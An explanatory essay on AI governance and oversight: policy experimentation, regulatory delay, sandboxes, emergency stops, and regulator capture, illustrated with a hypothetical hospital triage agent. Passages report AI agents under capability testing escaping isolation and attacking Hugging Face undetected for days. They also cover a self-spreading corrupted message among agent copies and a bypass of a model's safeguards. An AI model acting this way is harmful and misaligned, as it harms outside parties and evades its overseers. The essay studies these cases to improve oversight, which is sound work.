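|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

A hospital that starts at setting 1 and moves one step at a time reaches setting 3 and stops, because settings 2 and 4 are both worse. It never finds setting 8, though a hospital that starts at setting 5 or higher does.

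This is one reason to let several bodies search at once. *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) uses mathematics and simulations to study federated organisations, whose subunits look for policies in parallel and can combine their discoveries. As Cai and Treisman describe it, the model compares one sophisticated central searcher with several subunits that can use different strategies. The searchers follow fixed procedures, and a problem is harder when the relation between policy and outcome has more bends. The benefit of searching in parallel first rises and then falls as problems get harder.

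A simplified version of the example shows how this can happen. If there is only one peak, any hospital that keeps climbing will reach it, so extra hospitals add nothing. With the nine settings in the table, a hospital that starts at random finds the best one 56% of the time, while at least one of three hospitals finds it 91% of the time. If there were 100 peaks, all equally easy to reach, one hospital would find the best 1% of the time, and at least one of three would find it 3% of the time. Two extra hospitals add 36 percentage points on the moderately hard problem but only two on the very hard one.

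In *Searching for Good Policies* (2008), the political economist Steven Callander explains why people may stop searching for better policies even when they can try any policy they like. In his model, voters know how a policy change should affect outcomes on average, but they are less certain about the effects of larger changes. They care only about the present period, and they dislike both missing their goal and uncertainty, so their expected loss is the square of the expected gap between the outcome and their goal, plus the variance of the outcome.

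Suppose the gap is 4, and each unit of policy change is expected to close it by 1 but adds 4 to the variance. Doing nothing has a loss of 4² = 16. Changing policy by two units has an expected loss of 2² + 8 = 12, the lowest possible. If the gap is 10, the best first change is eight units. Callander concludes that early changes should often be large, and that small ones make more sense later, once voters have tried policies on both sides of their goal.

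But if the two-unit change widens the gap to 6, the best next move in the same direction has an expected loss of 20, so the voters go back to the old policy, with its loss of 16, and never try again. With these numbers, the first trial has about a 14% chance of going badly enough for this to happen. The voters stop because one bad result makes further trials in that direction look too risky, and because they place no value on what another trial would teach their successors. This happens even though nobody in the model is corrupt or misinformed by a rival. An overseer who valued what later decision-makers would learn could have reason to continue.

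### Who should run the trials

Cai and Treisman object that Kollman and colleagues' model is about search strategy, not about centralised and decentralised government. Even a highly centralised state can order different trials in different places, as the British pilots show. In Cai and Treisman's own model, candidates compete for votes by promising familiar or experimental policies. There, centralisation usually produces at least as many local experiments as decentralisation, and often more.

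One reason is that local governments can wait for someone else to take the risk. If a trial sets one region back five points and yields a lesson worth one point to each of ten regions, no region will run it alone, though together they would gain five points. A national politician who needs votes in several regions will count more of the benefit. Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* uses a different model and finds that centralisation leads to more innovation when local governments are numerous or fairly similar. The 200 hospitals are numerous, so leaving each to experiment for itself may produce few experiments.

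Central control has its own problem in Cai and Treisman's model, where competition pushes national candidates to place risky trials in districts whose votes they don't need to win. A ministry could similarly test the triage agent's boldest settings in hospitals whose patients have little political influence. An independent body that chose the trial hospitals by lot would prevent this.

Callander favours what his business school, Stanford GSB (2015), calls "progressive federalism", in which states try different policies and the federal government later adopts the best. His example is the Affordable Care Act, which adopted parts of an earlier Massachusetts health reform. But legislators don't always choose the policy that worked best. They may copy one because they expect it to help them win re-election, as Karch (2024) points out in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*.

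### When the results arrive late

Even a regulator with reliable data can do harm by reacting to old figures. Let x(t) be the error at time t, such as the number of patients above what the specialist clinics can take. In each round, the regulator orders a correction equal to a fraction k of the error it last observed, and its figures are d rounds old. Then

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k·x(t − d).

With no delay, the error shrinks towards zero for any k between 0 and 2. With figures one round old, k must stay below 1, and with figures two rounds old, below 0.618. The table shows what happens to an error that has stood at 100 for some time. A negative number means unused places at the clinics.

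| Round | k = 0.8, no delay | k = 0.8, one round late | k = 0.8, two rounds late | k = 0.3, two rounds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| 2 | 4 | −60 | −60 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | −76 | −140 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | −28 | −156 | −11 |
| 5 | 0 | 33 | −108 | −23 |
| 6 | 0 | 55 | 4 | −26 |
| 7 | 0 | 29 | 129 | −23 |
| 8 | 0 | −15 | 215 | −16 |

With no delay, correcting 80% of the excess each round removes it almost at once. When the figures are two rounds old, the regulator keeps cutting referrals for two rounds after it has nearly solved the problem, because its reports still show an excess of 100. It then overcorrects in the other direction, and by round 8 the excess is more than twice what it was at the start. Correcting only 30% each round is slower, but the excess settles down.

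The limit on k falls as the delay grows. A regulator that acts monthly on year-old figures has to keep k below about 0.126. Delay also lowers the limit for mutual adjustment, from 40% each to about 12% each for the five regulators in the earlier example if their shared figure is two rounds old.

The regulator can also make large corrections if it waits for each one to show up in the data before making the next. In the two-round case, it would cut the error to 20, wait until round 3, and then cut it to 4. This is often the better method, provided the vendor doesn't change the agent in the meantime. If the vendor releases a new version every month and the regulator's data take three months to arrive, the regulator will always be judging a version that is no longer in use.

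This model leaves out a great deal. Officials don't correct a fixed share of an error, and clinics can't have unlimited empty places. But it illustrates why faster reporting and bolder correction should go together. A legislature that tells a regulator to act decisively but gives it only last year's figures could make the problem worse.

### Two revisions made before any results

Colorado's legislators revised their AI law without waiting for evidence. The original act, from May 2024, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers to assess the effects of their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't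 agree on the changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before that date, Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that the campaign group EPIC thinks the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements." The old duties never took effect, so legislators had no evidence of what they would cost companies or how much discrimination they would prevent. They had predictions from companies and campaigners, and undecided lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

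Lobbying and federal pressure explain this history better than learning from results does. But they don't explain all of it, since Polis had asked for changes long before the Justice Department set up its task force against state AI laws. From the start, the debate also included doubts about whether small companies and state officials could cope with the original duties. Legislators replaced the whole act when they could have tested those doubts by applying the full duties to one field, such as insurance, and the notice-based rules elsewhere, then comparing the results.

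The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems before most of them took effect. They were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, and will now start in December 2027 or August 2028. The main reasons given in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) are that member states were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules, and that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission feared that these delays would raise costs and slow innovation.

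The Commission therefore responded to evidence about preparation for the rules, not about their effects on patients, workers or claimants. It had consulted widely, and one call for evidence drew 513 responses. Companies had an obvious interest in asking for more time, and the Commission presented the proposal as part of a wider programme to cut regulatory burdens. It estimated that the whole package would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. Both the capacity problem and the pressure were real, but it isn't clear from the proposal how much each contributed.

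The Commission made no formal impact assessment because, it said, there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared." That is hard to accept, since it could have compared its own proposal, a start date that depended on the standards, with a fixed new date or with starting in the sectors whose authorities were ready. Linking the start to the standards has a sensible purpose, because companies can't easily follow rules that nobody has spelled out. But it also gives companies that help to write the standards a reason to work slowly, so a latest possible date is important.

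### Trials, expiry dates and approved changes

Several legal devices are meant to make correction routine. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. The Commission's proposal would expand the use of sandboxes and real-world testing, and would have the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

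Some of the best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that firms that entered it raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms that hadn't. This suggests that sandboxes help companies find investors, perhaps because a regulator has looked at the product. It doesn't show that customers were safer or that the regulator wrote better rules.

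A sandbox is also small, so it can miss rare faults. If five hospitals tested the triage agent for six months, together they would handle 15,000 cases. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 would have a 22% chance of harming nobody in the trial, and if one or two cases did occur, staff might not recognise them. A sandbox is better suited to finding common problems, such as nurses misreading the agent's rankings.

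Sunset clauses force a decision on old rules that might otherwise never be reviewed, but renewal can become a habit. Sixteen surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and after a short extension Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which let investigators obtain business records, lapsed in 2020 after Congress failed to agree on its renewal. An expiry date also doesn't produce the evidence needed for the decision. If the triage agent's error limit expires after two years, the regulator has to start collecting comparable data in the first month.

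The FDA uses a different method for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies for approval. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and how it has weighed the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each passes the agreed tests.

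For the triage agent, the plan might let the vendor adjust the caution setting within a fixed range. The vendor would first test each adjustment on 3,000 past emergencies, then try it in ten hospitals, and return to the old setting if more patients came back as emergencies. An accepted plan could avoid most of the harm that a 30-day review of each correction would cause, because the regulator would have reviewed the method in advance. But a plan covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. If the vendor replaced the underlying model with another company's, the old tests might miss the new model's faults, so the regulator should ask for a new application.

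### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects all these devices. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other equipment, habits and businesses depend on it, and change is slow and expensive.

While the triage agent is on trial in five hospitals, the regulator could have it redesigned using little more than the vendor's time. But five hospitals send only ten extra patients a day to the specialist clinics, and nobody notices. At 200 hospitals, the 400 extra patients a day are a serious problem, but by then the hospitals have rearranged their shifts, the insurers have built their claims systems around the agent's output, and new nurses have never ranked patients without it.

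Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could correct later, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. That means choosing options whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, and keeping alternatives available. Nuclear power was one of his main examples of a technology that was hard to correct, because its plants were large and took so long to build that planners learnt about their mistakes years after committing to construction.

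A regulator could apply this to the triage agent by limiting how fast it spreads. If the number of hospitals using it could only double every six months, going from five to 200 would take about three years instead of one night, and the trend would have time to appear in the clinics' figures. The regulator could also require hospitals to work without the agent for one day a month, so that nurses keep their triage skills, and require the vendor to keep records in a format that a competitor's product can read. But a day a month without the agent gives up about 3% of its benefit, and if the agent is better than the nurses, slower adoption means more missed emergencies in the hospitals that have to wait. These measures make most sense when the harm is uncertain and withdrawing the agent would otherwise be difficult.

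Rules also become entrenched. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that a policy trial creates supporters and opponents faster than it creates evidence, because companies immediately start to invest and hire around the new rule. An auditor who makes a living checking triage software will defend the audit rule whatever the trial finds. A vendor that has paid for audits may defend it as well, since the cost keeps out smaller rivals. A regulator can weaken this effect by announcing before the trial which result would end the rule, and by publishing the figures as they arrive.

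## Harm that spreads too fast or cannot be undone

The most serious objection to incremental correction is that it works only if people notice a mistake while they can still fix it. Some harms are over before anyone has data to act on. Others can't be undone, as when a patient dies before a regulator corrects the triage agent's settings.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) take the objection seriously, although they studied under Lindblom and share most of his views. They list several features that make trial and error unsuitable for some environmental risks. A single trial may expose billions of people. Its effects may be permanent, as when a species dies out. The evidence may also come late, as it did with the pesticide DDT, which scientists needed about 25 years to show convincingly was harmful. AI products can have the same features. An update can reach every hospital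 in one night, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can't recall the copies people download.

### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) describes two properties of systems that together make some accidents unavoidable. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't see or understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, processes run quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it.

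Perrow gives the example of an oil tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. Oil seeped from the damaged tank into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Nobody had designed a connection between the tank and the engine room, and the crew could not have known that one now existed.

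Perrow classed nuclear plants as dangerous because they are tightly coupled and their parts interact in complex ways. A dam is also tightly coupled, but its parts interact simply, so its operators can usually see what is going wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department rarely stops teaching in another. The triage agent could become dangerous in the same way as a nuclear plant if the hospitals' and insurers' copies reacted to each other in unplanned ways and the hospitals no longer had enough nurses to work without it.

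Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them. Tight coupling requires staff to carry out orders immediately, which favours central command, while complexity requires the people nearest the problem to diagnose it themselves and sometimes ignore the manual. He said "we could not find a way to have both."

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider him too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he examines, and that engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep planes far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. Dulac and colleagues also discuss aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. But that sailor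 can only abort, and in peacetime the pilot can usually try again or land elsewhere. It is much easier to give many people the power to stop something when a mistaken stop does little harm.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a corrupted message causes every copy of the triage agent that reads it to pass it on. The 200 hospitals run 100 copies each, and the number of affected copies doubles every hour, starting from one. Stopping the spread after 2 hours would leave 4 affected copies, and stopping it after 10 hours would leave 1,024. After 14 hours, 16,384 of the 20,000 copies would be affected.

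The number of affected copies doubles every hour here, so acting after five hours instead of ten leaves 32 affected copies instead of 1,024, a reduction of 97%. If harm grew by the same amount each hour, acting twice as fast would only halve it. Slowing the spread works equally well. If the number doubles every *T* hours, it reaches 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* hours, so doubling *T* has the same effect as halving *t*. The vendor could increase *T* by loosening the coupling, for example by limiting how many messages the copies exchange.

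The delay includes the time people take to notice the problem, recognise that it isn't only local, decide what to do and reach the affected copies. Suppose a nurse notices strange rankings after an hour. Her hospital can switch off its own copies, but by then the message may have reached other hospitals. If she can call the vendor directly, and the vendor shuts down the agent within another hour, the total stops at 4. If her hospital has to report to a regulator, which checks the report and orders a shutdown at hour 10, the total stops at 1,024.

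The vendor might also see the problem first, as a surge of messages on its servers, and should then be able to act without waiting for a nurse or a regulator. Who should have the power to stop the system therefore depends on who sees the harm first and who can reach the component that the institutions share.

### What a mistaken stop costs

Suppose 200 hospitals use copies of the same agent, and each hospital has a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the agent is dangerous. On average, this mistake will happen twice a month. Each mistake will stop the agent at one hospital if hospitals can switch off only their own copies, but at all 200 if any hospital can switch off the agent everywhere.

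The number of institutions halted also affects how sure an overseer should be before acting. Suppose an alarm comes after two hours, and checking it would take two more. If the alarm is real, waiting lets the number of affected copies grow from 4 to 16. If it is false, stopping the agent everywhere during the check costs 400 hospital-hours of service. Let each additional affected copy do as much harm as 50 hospital-hours without the agent, so waiting costs 12 × 50 = 600 if the alarm is real. With probability *p* that it is real, stopping at once is better when

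600*p* > 400(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above 40%. If the same alarm came after five hours, waiting would add 96 affected copies, and a probability of about 8% would be enough. If the message had not yet left the first hospital, that hospital could contain it by switching off only its own copies, at a cost of two hospital-hours. It should then do so if the probability is above 0.3%.

These figures support letting hospitals stop their own copies on slight suspicion but requiring more evidence for a general stop. The vendor's software could combine the two by pausing the agent everywhere when three hospitals switch it off on the same day. If hospitals made their mistakes independently, three mistaken stops would fall on the same day less than once in 50 years. However, an alarming news story could make many hospitals switch it off together. A vendor that fears lawsuits over a mistaken stop may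 also wait for much more certainty than 8%.

### Three failures compared

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how useful a very short stop can be. One firm's program began selling share-index futures at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The official report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, values these contracts at about $1.9 billion. At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, without having to diagnose the cause of the crash. Some buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

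The pause covered only the futures, though. A second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about the same time, and the original program kept selling until 2:51. The SEC's chairman said that differences between exchanges' trading rules had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. In June 2010, exchanges therefore began pausing trading in a large company's shares at the same time as each other if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the main US share index has normally halted the whole stock market for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

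Choosing the trigger and the length of a pause is difficult. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. In January 2016, a new rule closed China's stock markets early on two days in the same week, and the regulator suspended the rule. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before the markets closed, so the rule may have deepened the falls it was meant to interrupt.

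In July 2024, a failure spread through CrowdStrike, a shared supplier of security software to airlines, banks, hospitals and many other organisations. The company withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That is an average of about 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but didn't repair the others. Many could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99% of its Windows software was back online on 29 July, ten days after the failure.

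Customers could not delay this type of update, so even cautious hospitals received it at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages. If the triage agent's vendor updated two hospitals first and waited a day, it would catch a fault that crashed computers before the other 198 received the update, but a fault that harmed one patient in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed and reach them too.

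The third case began in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI published its account in August as the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and independent organisations released their own reports.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then began containing them. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. As in the Medicare portal case, the organisation under attack had no control over the agents attacking it.

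| Failure | Who could notice it first | Who could stop it at the source | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures trading, 2010 | The exchange's software | The exchange | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale to the pause |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Customers whose computers crashed | CrowdStrike | 78 minutes to withdraw the update; ten days to restore about 99% of computers |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, or OpenAI if it had been watching its agents closely | OpenAI | Nine days from the start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery |

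The stop came fastest where one organisation could detect the problem and act on it. The exchange also had an easier task, because software can measure a falling price immediately. The triage agent's vendor could likewise pause an update if the share of patients ranked as routine suddenly doubled, but it could not react as quickly to missed emergencies, which may take days to discover.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

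In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop a product at its source. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, a model that could find software vulnerabilities with little prompting, and Fable 5, a restricted version for consumers. Bailey (2026) recounts in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that within days the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

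The order worked quickly because one company controlled access to the models. It also cut off many more users than it named. If the triage agent had run on one of these models, all 200 hospitals could have lost it without warning, even though the order had nothing to do with triage.

When Bailey wrote in mid-July, the government had not officially explained why it imposed the restrictions or why it lifted them. Anonymous officials and others close to the government pointed to Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Bailey, weaker models that had been public since October 2025 had the same vulnerability. The same vulnerability can do more damage in a more capable model, so the suspension may not have been a mistake. But without official reasons, nobody outside the government could judge whether the danger justified it, and other developers could not tell what would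 lead to another order.

Bailey proposes a scale that sets the response to each level of risk in advance, with rules on who decides, what evidence and notice are required, and what right there is to challenge the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary rulemaking.

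Publishing a weakness may help attackers use it, which justifies delaying a public explanation in an emergency, but not acting without a process. A law could let an official suspend a system for 72 hours, after which a court or another agency would have to examine the evidence and approve any extension. In the earlier calculation, an overseer could be right to stop the agent even when there was a 92% chance that the alarm was false. If officials acted on such weak evidence, most of their stops would be mistaken, so they would need a fast way to reverse them.

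### Starting with strong protections

Morone and Woodhouse think regulators can use trial and error even with dangerous technologies. In their account, it works well when people can bear the effects of a mistake and get clear results fairly soon. When either condition is missing, regulators should try to create it. They can limit the damage a mistake could do, test for the worst dangers, and relax the limits as evidence comes in. If results take too long, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium.

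The book's best example is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and cause an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health at first prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, with stricter measures for riskier work. Researchers then tested some of the worst possibilities under controlled conditions. The results were reassuring, so the institutes gradually removed the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. By the time the book was published, scientists had carried out thousands of experiments without a known health problem.

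A regulator could introduce the triage agent in the same way. At first, five hospitals would use it, a nurse would confirm every ranking, and copies in different hospitals could not exchange messages. The vendor would send corrupted messages to copies on a closed network to see whether the messages spread. If they didn't, the regulator could relax one restriction at a time. The regulator would need the power to impose these conditions before the agent went on sale, which is an argument for some form of licensing.

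This method depends on containment, which is sometimes impossible. Morone and Woodhouse found that regulators could not contain damage to the ozone layer or test it realistically, and that international action was difficult because countries had different interests. Containment can also fail during a test. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face. Tests of a new safety system contributed to the Chernobyl disaster, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*.

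Small trials also provide little evidence about rare failures of the whole system. As with the agent's error limit, showing that a risk is probably below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each emergency tests whether the system misranks a patient, so 200 hospitals can supply 3,000 trials fairly quickly. The risk that an update disables every copy at once is tested only once per update, so at one update a month, 3,000 trials would take 250 years. The regulator would have to rely on engineering analysis and on limits that hold even if the analysis is wrong, such as never updating all the hospitals on the same day.

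Evidence from trials cannot determine how strong the first protections should be either. Keeping the agent in five hospitals for a year protects the other 195 from its faults, but it also denies them any benefit. Morone and Woodhouse accept that such choices need political judgement. They also acknowledge that luck, and harms that had not yet appeared, may partly explain the good American safety record they describe.

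Once a fast-moving failure has begun, there may be no time for careful analysis or trial and error. For such crises, Morone and Woodhouse recommend simulations like those pilots use. Each year, the vendor, hospitals and regulator could rehearse shutting down the triage agent, including a call to the emergency line at night. They would find out whether anyone answered and how long the hospitals took to return to manual triage, but they could rehearse only the failures that somebody had thought of.

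## Incentives and accountability of the overseers

A regulator that has rehearsed shutting down the triage agent may still be reluctant to do it. Its budget may depend on a minister who has promised shorter waiting lists, and its engineers may hope to work for the vendor one day. Overseers have careers, budgets and reputations to protect, and how a country organises oversight affects who can put pressure on them. The calculations so far have mostly left this out by treating overseers as honest people who make mistakes.

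### Pressure on a single body

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that mainly benefits themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. It can happen because companies have more at stake than any single member of the public. Suppose a stricter test of the triage agent would cost the vendor $20 million a year and spare two million patients an average of $15 each in harm. The test would prevent $30 million of harm, so it is worth having. But the vendor could rationally spend millions opposing it, while no patient would spend an afternoon supporting it to avoid $15 of harm.

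A regulator can be captured without bribery if its staff come to see problems as the vendor does. This may happen when they speak to the vendor every week and never meet a patient. If one national body oversees the agent, the vendor has to win over only that body.

Elected politicians can also put pressure on a regulator. Del Angel and Richardson, in *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability*, studied American states in the early twentieth century that put previously independent bank regulators under the governor. Afterwards, fewer of the banks these regulators supervised failed during campaigns for governor. There was no such change for national banks or during campaigns for other offices. The regulators probably postponed closing weak banks until after the vote. The delay had some benefit, because it reduced business bankruptcies during the campaigns. A health minister facing an election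 might similarly prefer to leave a faulty triage agent running, because shutting it down would lengthen queues, which patients would notice sooner than misranked emergencies.

### Competition and shared blame

When several bodies oversee an industry, companies may be able to choose the most lenient. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, after its previous regulators became more critical of its property valuations and some of its riskier loans. The agency's funding came from fees paid by the firms it supervised. One of them, Washington Mutual, supplied up to 15% of its revenue, according to Senate investigators. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

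Overlapping duties can also let each body blame the others. Suppose investigating a suspected fault takes a regulator three units of effort, and ignoring a real fault brings ten units of blame on the same scale. If there is an even chance that the fault is real, a regulator with sole responsibility can expect five units of blame for ignoring it, so it will investigate. If four regulators would share the blame equally, each can expect only 1.25 units, so none of them will investigate.

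In Flint, Michigan, lead from old pipes entered the tap water after the city changed its supply in 2014. The state enforced drinking-water law, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supervised the state. The EPA's inspector general later found that the agency's regional office had enough authority and information to issue an emergency order in June 2015, seven months before the EPA did so. The office had believed that the state's actions prevented it from stepping in. At a congressional hearing in 2016, the governor put much of the blame on the EPA, and the head of the EPA put much of it on the state.

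### Two examiners at the same bank

Leniency is hard to measure, because a regulator that rarely objects may oversee well-run firms. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same American banks between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most smaller state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so neither examiner should regularly arrive at a worse time than the other. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 and cover a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk.

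The federal examiners were stricter. In Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), an earlier version with detailed figures, federal examiners made 62% of downgrades and state examiners made 38%. That ratio of about 1.6 to 1 is a little less than the "almost twice" in the paper's summary. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the scores for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

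Banks responded to the stricter federal examiners. During federal turns, they reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits. Some of these figures began to change two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests banks were preparing for them. Lending grew at the same rate under both sets of examiners.

The stricter examiners may have been too strict, so the researchers also looked at what happened to the banks later. States with larger gaps between federal and state ratings had more bank failures. Banks with a gap one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) larger were about 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. The researchers accept that these patterns don't prove leniency caused the trouble.

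They also examined what happened when the examiners began taking turns instead of both visiting every year. Compared with similar banks whose supervision didn't change, the banks that switched received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Taking turns saved money, but it probably weakened supervision by removing the stricter examiner half the time.

The researchers tested three explanations for the states' leniency.

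| Explanation | What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| State examiners protect the local economy | Unemployment and house prices | The gap grew by about 50% when unemployment rose by one standard deviation, and by about 20% when house-price growth fell by the same measure |
| State examiners lack resources | Training, experience, staff numbers and budgets | The gap was smaller where states spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners; staff numbers and total budgets made no clear difference |
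| Banks have captured state examiners | Corruption convictions, integrity rankings and examiners' later jobs | No consistent link; examiners from lenient states moved into finance less often |

The evidence against capture is weaker than the evidence for the other two explanations. The 2012 draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) said that capture could explain some of the differences, but later versions dropped this claim. The researchers also used examiners' later jobs in finance both as a sign of skill and as a test of whether examiners were pleasing future employers, and a single measure can't separate the two. State examiners were especially lenient with larger banks, which fits all three explanations because larger banks pay higher fees, employ more local people and are harder to understand. States with more lenient examiners also attracted more new banks, as would be expected if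 regulators compete for banks.

The state regulators' association, CSBS (2012), objected to the first draft. It said that the two sides coordinate their examinations and usually agree on ratings, so researchers can't treat a rating as the work of one examiner. If so, the remaining gap is more striking, because coordination should have made the ratings more alike. CSBS argued more convincingly that a harsher rating isn't necessarily a better one, and that local examiners may know why a weak-looking bank is sound. It also pointed out that federal agencies had been lenient with the largest banks. In November 2008, Citigroup still had a middling rating of 3 for its access to cash when its federal regulator was close to shutting Citigroup's national banks.

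The finding that regulators can enforce the same rules differently carries over most easily to AI. If the triage agent's vendor employs 3,000 people in one region, that region's regulator may hesitate to suspend the product during a recession. The size of the difference can't carry over, because bank examiners have decades of experience with a common rating scale, and a bank changes slowly between visits, while the vendor may replace its model every month. The study also covered only banks that already had good ratings when their turns began.

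AI regulators could, however, copy the method. Suppose two auditors take turns reviewing updates, and one objects to 20% of them and the other to 10%. A regulator would need about 200 reviews from each auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With one product updated monthly, that would take 33 years, but with 40 such products it would take about ten months.

### Europe's move to central supervision

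In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 euro area banking groups from national authorities, which kept the smaller banks. Most of the 120 had assets above €30 billion. Before the change, the ECB and the national authorities reviewed the accounts of 130 banks and classified an extra €136 billion of loans and other assets as non-performing. Part of this increase came from applying one definition to all the banks, but much of it came from examining the loans more closely.

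In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig compared the capital that different banks set aside for loans to the same company. Banks under the ECB had to set aside more than banks under national supervisors. National supervisors had treated larger banks more leniently, and the ECB largely ended this. But the banks' own estimates of risk became less informative, perhaps because a central supervisor standardises methods that had reflected local knowledge. Some risky lending moved to smaller banks, and companies that relied on the more strictly supervised banks reduced investment and employment.

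The American and European studies together provide fairly good evidence that supervisors further from the local economy are stricter, but they don't show that distance always improves supervision. A central regulator could similarly end the favours a large AI vendor receives at home but also lose useful information about individual hospitals. Smaller vendors might then attract the riskiest uses if they remained under local regulators.

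### Auditors and regulators that depend on the company

An auditor chosen and paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, whether oversight is centralised or distributed. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that auditors may go easy on developers to win repeat work. He suggests requiring developers to change auditors periodically, though he acknowledges that a new auditor needs time to learn the system.

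*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a more thorough remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit. For some of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, it's hard to tell which mattered most. The rechecks would be harder to copy for the triage agent, since a second auditor can measure a chimney again but may never learn what happened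 to a misranked patient.

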